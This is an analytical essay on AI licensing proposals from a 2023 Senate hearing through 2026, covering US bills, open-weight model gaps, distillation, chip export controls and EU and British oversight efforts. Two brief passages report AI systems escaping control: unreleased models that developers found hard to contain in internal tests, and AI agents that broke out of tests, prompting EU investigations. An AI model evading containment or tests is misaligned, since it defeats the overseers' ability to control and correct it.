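Hartzog (2023), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, identified four of them: transparency, reducing bias, ethical principles, and giving individuals control over their data. He put audits, assessments and certifications in the same category when they are used alone. Transparency fails because a person may know that a system is making a decision about them and still be unable to do anything about it. Reducing bias can make a system more dangerous, because facial recognition that works equally well on everyone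 is a better tool for anyone who wants to watch everyone.

Hartzog's evidence came mostly from privacy law, where he said 25 years of procedural rules had been "a spectacular failure". Companies had turned the rules into box-checking exercises while continuing to collect data. While lawmakers and companies asked for transparency, ethical principles and consent in facial recognition, firms scraped faces and personal data from across the web. This is a fair warning about rules that never forbid anything, but it applies less clearly to frontier models, where a test might find a specific danger before release and a regulator could act on the result.

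Hartzog instead wanted companies to be liable for how they design AI systems. He argued that a design makes some actions easier and others harder, so the law should treat a harmful AI system as it treats a defective product. He rejected the view that there are no bad AI systems, only bad users, and with it the advice to "regulate uses of technology, not the technology itself", which is quite close to the advice Dally gave Ossoff. He also wanted companies to owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to the people who depend on them. American law has long used duties like these where one party is vulnerable to another. A duty of loyalty would forbid a company to profit by betraying its users.

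Hartzog's third recommendation was to ban some practices entirely. The list in his written testimony includes emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, and fully automated hiring and firing. He said that lawmakers who begin with guardrails take for granted that a system should exist.

Hartzog also supported licensing directly, although he did not discuss it in his opening statement. He wrote that a license makes an institution prove itself worthy of trust "as a prerequisite to market entry", and that this could be "a powerful correction" to harmful business models. A company would have to show that its system is safe, whereas at present society bears the risk until someone shows that the system is dangerous. He wanted licensing combined with substantive duties and strong liability rules, and suggested that a new federal agency could coordinate the work. He would presumably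 consider a license that a company could earn by completing a checklist to be another half measure.

Hartzog's testimony in effect replies to Dally's genie remark, though he wrote it before hearing Dally speak. He argued that people build AI systems on purpose and can prohibit or reshape them, so lawmakers should accept that "the toothpaste is never out of the tube". He was writing about design and deployment. A law can stop employers from using emotion recognition on job applicants however many copies of the software exist. His claim is wrong if applied to published weights.

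Hartzog conceded that Ossoff's example of a person using a portable model to build a weapon is a much harder case. He agreed that the problem needed international cooperation and suggested making American rules compatible with those of the European Union. But he doubted that any system could follow every copy of a model, and he worried that governments might try anyway, with "a level of surveillance that we've never before seen", and still fail. Ossoff shared the concern. Know-your-customer rules raise a milder form of the same worry, because checking the customers of a few large data centers is a more limited intrusion than searching everyone's computers for a file. Smith acknowledged in writing that Congress would have to balance such rules against privacy and freedom of expression.

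### Whom a license would protect

Critics often object that licensing protects the companies already in the market, because they have lawyers and money for the process that a newcomer may lack. Dally hinted at this in his opening statement when he said AI tools should be available to everyone and "not concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms". The technology news site GeekWire raised the objection with Smith by phone after the hearing.

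Smith called the point critical. He said that the license should cover only the most powerful applications and those with the greatest effect on people's rights, and that Congress had to think about how onerous to make it. He said a regime open in effect to only a few companies "would be a huge step backwards". These aims are sensible, but he did not say how to achieve them. His plan to let developers of advanced models use only licensed data centers also makes concentration worse, because it leaves them more dependent on the large cloud companies, including Microsoft.

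The objection is weakest for frontier models. A company that can spend a hundred million dollars on training can probably also afford to apply for a license, so the cost of computing power keeps out far more competitors than the paperwork would. The objection is much stronger for Smith's imaginary academic, whose model might cost little to build. But Smith also used that model as an example of a cheap system that could be extremely dangerous, so exempting small developers would protect competition but leave that case unregulated.

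### Licensing proposals after 2023

After the hearing, Smith told GeekWire that he expected an executive order first and that legislation would start moving in 2024. President Biden signed an order on 30 October 2023 that made developers report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. This was roughly the notice Smith had asked for, but the order did not require a license. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

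No licensing law followed the framework. Blumenthal was still holding hearings on AI oversight in September 2024, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript. In September 2025, he and Hawley tried again with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and forbid them to deploy a system if they did not. This is narrower than a license because developers would not have to pass the tests.

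In May 2025, Smith testified with Sam Altman at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on "Winning the AI Race" and said that the contest with China would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. This is compatible with his 2023 export plan, which was also meant to spread American technology. But he sounded much more like Dally than he had when he testified that licensing was "indispensable" in certain high-risk cases.

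The main federal bill of 2026 relies on audits and disclosure. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. They drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The sponsors' summary, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), lists risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and model cards (short public descriptions of a model), but not a license for developers or government approval before release. The duties increase with the developer's size, and Franklin said the bill focused on a "handful of companies". This spares small firms the burden raised in GeekWire, but it would probably also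 spare Smith's academic. OpenAI, whose chief executive had proposed licensing in 2023, endorsed the bill's outside reviews in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The FRONTIER Act did keep some licensing, but for auditors. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, contrasted the act with a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would let evaluators certify themselves without meeting any standards or licensing requirements. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Hartzog had expected much the same of audits in general.

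Senators were meanwhile discussing a stronger power. Their draft bill would impose a "duty of care" on AI developers and let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A power to block is still weaker than a licensing requirement, because if the regulator is slow or short of staff, a model can go on sale before anyone blocks it, when a licensing requirement would have kept it off the market.

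Anthropic's draft would make blocking a system even harder. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) gives the threshold as a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas Hartzog had wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on state laws.

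Some advocates wanted Congress to go further than any of these bills. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking the Senate for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They wanted evaluators to examine models before even internal deployment, which a license to deploy could easily miss. Later that month, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* on a more modest Senate measure, under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

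It was doubtful that even the duty of care could become law. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating it with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, and he said Congress could guard against the gravest threats without giving up the American lead. But Trump said in mid-September that the government already had enough power to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. The article presented this as a sign that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

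## Whether models and chips have proved controllable

Congress never enacted the licensing plan, so nobody can say how well it would have worked. But the witnesses' conflicting claims are easier to check than in 2023. Researchers now measure how long published models take to match private ones, and the United States has spent four years trying to keep its best chips out of China.

### How far open models trail

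The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the end of May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The 8-point difference in score was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) added that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

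Some other tests found a larger gap. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. In August, a British government institute had estimated four to seven months for the same skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). American government evaluators put one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, eight months behind, according to FutureSearch. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

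On any of these figures, Dally was right that one company cannot keep a capability to itself for long. If a closed model became able to help with some dangerous task in January, an open-weight model might do the same between May and November. A license for closed models would contain the capability only for those months, which software companies could use to repair weaknesses and health authorities could use to prepare.

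The leading open-weight models are now Chinese, whereas in September 2023 Meta's Llama 2 was among the best. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the top open model in Epoch AI's cybersecurity ranking. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI offered for download on 27 July 2026, rivals models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). Washington could therefore no longer impose Bengio's 2023 remedy, a halt to publishing large models, by itself. Dally had warned that people who couldn't create models in the United States would create them somewhere else, and this happened even without an American ban.

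All these comparisons leave out the strongest models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, so the true gap is wider than the measured one by an unknown amount. These models are also the clearest exception to Dally's metaphor, since their developers have kept them from the public by not releasing them. But according to Axios, the companies found them hard to contain or control in internal tests.

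### Distillation

A developer that keeps its model's weights private still sells the model's answers, and competitors can train their own models on them. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and developers use the results to train a "student", usually a smaller model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents on the practice for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an open-weight model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay for a hard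 question once and can reuse the answer many times.

An earlier Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the same way. Although the weights were private, the models were still useful to the buyers that most worried the senators.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation is legal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. It can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

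If the American official is right, Chinese developers depend on access to American models, and a strict know-your-customer rule for those models would leave them further behind. If the other two are right, such a rule would annoy many honest customers and slow China only a little. The papers and patents show that the practice is common, but they can't show how far behind Chinese models would be without it.

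### Nvidia's campaign for open weights

Kimi K3 made open models an urgent question in Washington. *Jensen Huang, Silicon Valley pushback against ban* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering sanctions, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that American companies should remain free to use Chinese open models. On 24 July, Huang, Microsoft's chief executive and dozens of technology companies signed a letter against curbing open-weight models, arguing that they make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable. In a second letter, published on 27 July with support from Microsoft, Palantir, Salesforce and others, Nvidia argued that "blanket restrictions on open frontier AI systems would weaken defensive capacity" and concentrate power in a few closed providers.

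The argument about defense has some force, because an organization can run an open model on its own machines and adapt it to look for weaknesses. But attackers can do the same, and as Semafor noted, users can remove an open model's guardrails. The word "blanket" also allows narrower rules, such as one against publishing a model that has failed a test of whether it helps with biological weapons.

Both camps had money at stake. Open models are cheaper to use, which could leave customers more to spend on Nvidia's hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their revenue from closed models, and *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI* (Hsiao, 2026) noted a report that they were lobbying for tighter controls. Microsoft's position had changed since 2023, when Smith told the senators that he did not know how a license should treat open models.

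Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, met Huang on 28 July and found the case compelling. The Straits Times reported that Warner mentioned Kimi and the growing number of American companies turning to open source, and doubted that this was "a genie we can put back in the bottle". Dally's metaphor fits a published model like Kimi K3 better than it fitted the frontier models the senators wanted to license in 2023.

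Huang returned to the subject on 1 December, in a private session with members of two House committees that lasted more than 11 hours. The members mostly wanted to know about chips that had reached China. In a five-page opening statement, Huang argued that American technology should anchor the world's AI infrastructure and that the United States must win the AI competition (Kanchwala, *Read Jensen Huang's Full Opening Statement To Congress* (2026)). His position on open models was more cautious than the one in the July letters. He said Americans should be able to use both open and closed models once the models had been rigorously evaluated, carried appropriate safety protections and met legal and national security requirements (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* (2026)). If a regulator did the evaluating, these conditions would be close to Smith's license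 to deploy. They could keep an American bank from using Kimi K3, but they would have no effect on a criminal who had already downloaded it.

### The case that chips are a chokepoint

Dally's second premise was that no nation controls a chokepoint. Sastry, Heim and co-authors made the fullest case to the contrary five months after the hearing, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They compared computing power with the other ingredients of AI, such as data and algorithms, and found it much easier to govern for four reasons:

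- **Detectability.** Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a data center that draws a great deal of electricity, which is hard to hide.
- **Excludability.** A government can stop a chip from reaching a buyer, but it can't do much to stop an idea.
- **Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and rate their performance, so a rule can set a numerical limit.
- **Concentration.** Very few companies can make the best chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

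Dally's answer to Blumenthal listed competing chip sellers but left out that they often depend on the same manufacturer, TSMC, which in turn depends on ASML's machines. He was still right in a literal sense, since the United States doesn't own either company and needs help from Taiwan and the Netherlands. Restricting chip supply therefore takes cooperation among a small group of friendly countries, though far less cooperation than Dally called for in his written testimony.

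Sastry and co-authors also warned that this approach has limits. Better algorithms and chips reduce the cost of reaching a given level of ability, so a fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective over time. A small, specialized model might be dangerous without needing much computing power, the problem Smith raised with his imaginary academic. Controls can also threaten privacy and concentrate power.

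### Chip controls since the hearing

The American controls have changed direction several times. The rules of October 2022 covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections. On 17 October 2023, five weeks after Dally testified, the Commerce Department dropped the test for connection speed and relied mainly on a chip's "total processing performance", which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Chips scoring 4,800 or more needed a license, and lower limits applied to chips that packed their performance into a small area.

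Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

148 × 16 = 2,368.

It was therefore legal to sell. The H800s that Chinese companies had already bought also remained useful. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train that model, which drew worldwide attention.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule that would have set conditions on chip exports to most of the world. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The administration also blocked sales of the H20 in April, then allowed them again in the summer. In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the far more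 powerful H200 if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the United States, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 scores about 15,800 by the same formula, more than three times the 2023 limit. Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits.

Blumenthal pointed out in 2023 that foreign companies could rent chips they couldn't import, and the most recent change, on 16 November 2026, addresses that gap. Overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia and certain other countries must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). This requirement is close to the know-your-customer rule that Smith proposed. Sellers also need new licenses to send advanced chips to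 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that sellers have 90 days to obtain licenses for pending sales. The Republican chairman of the House committee on China welcomed the new rule, but said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

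Chips also escape control through smuggling. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese firms. Its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion, and American officials suspect it of diverting some of the chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and returned to the post the same month.

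In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

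Smuggling shows that the controls are being evaded, but it also counts against Dally's claim that customers who were refused chips would simply go to another supplier, as does the rush to buy Nvidia's chips in 2023. Weak political will also allowed some of the evasion. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

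### What China can build for itself

On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site, in Inner Mongolia, uses chips from the Chinese company Huawei. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The estimate compares only two sites, and Chinese developers can also use smaller data centers, older Nvidia chips or chips rented abroad. Still, three years after Dally spoke of competitors around the world, the best Chinese alternative was not close in scale.

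His longer-term warning has held up better. DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). DeepSeek also published the code so other programmers can build on it, which is how the shift Dally predicted might begin. But the report covers only running a finished model, so it doesn't establish that Huawei's chips could replace Nvidia's for training a frontier model.

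Nvidia still argues from the same fear, and the first principle in Huang's Senate testimony was that the country is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and help it improve. But China already wanted its own chip industry before the controls, so selling it more Nvidia chips would not necessarily have stopped Huawei, and would have given Chinese developers more computing power in the meantime. It is hard to say which effect is larger over ten years, but in 2026 the shortage of computing power was clearly still holding China back.

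Given such a large difference in chips, the gap of only some months between models is surprising. Distillation, good engineering, and smuggled or rented chips probably all help explain it. The gap might be much wider if the controls leaked less, or the leading Chinese developers might need fewer chips than American officials assumed. The available measurements aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

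### Rules without every major power

Dally had written that safety rules would not be effective unless every major power took part. The European Union has gone ahead without waiting for the others. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

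These powers apply to American companies that want European customers, much as Blumenthal's example of Boeing suggested. It is less certain that the Commission can use them well. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026 over the incidents in which their AI agents broke out of tests. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers such tests.

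The American measure is weaker. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Nvidia joined, as it had the voluntary commitments of 2023. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Leading American companies have thus accepted common deadlines without a treaty or a Chinese signature. Because the commitments are voluntary and the audits have not yet happened, it is still unclear whether the companies will accept an auditor's unwelcome findings.

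Britain's proposal comes closest to what Dally asked for. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. So far the compact is only an aim. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), so a slow negotiation could delay rules that Britain can make alone.

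The case for including China is strongest for open-weight models, because the leading ones come from there and no American or European license can stop a Chinese company from publishing the next one. The American and Chinese governments have at least discussed distillation, a related problem. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials complained about it, and Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, AsiaOne reported, but made no concrete commitments.
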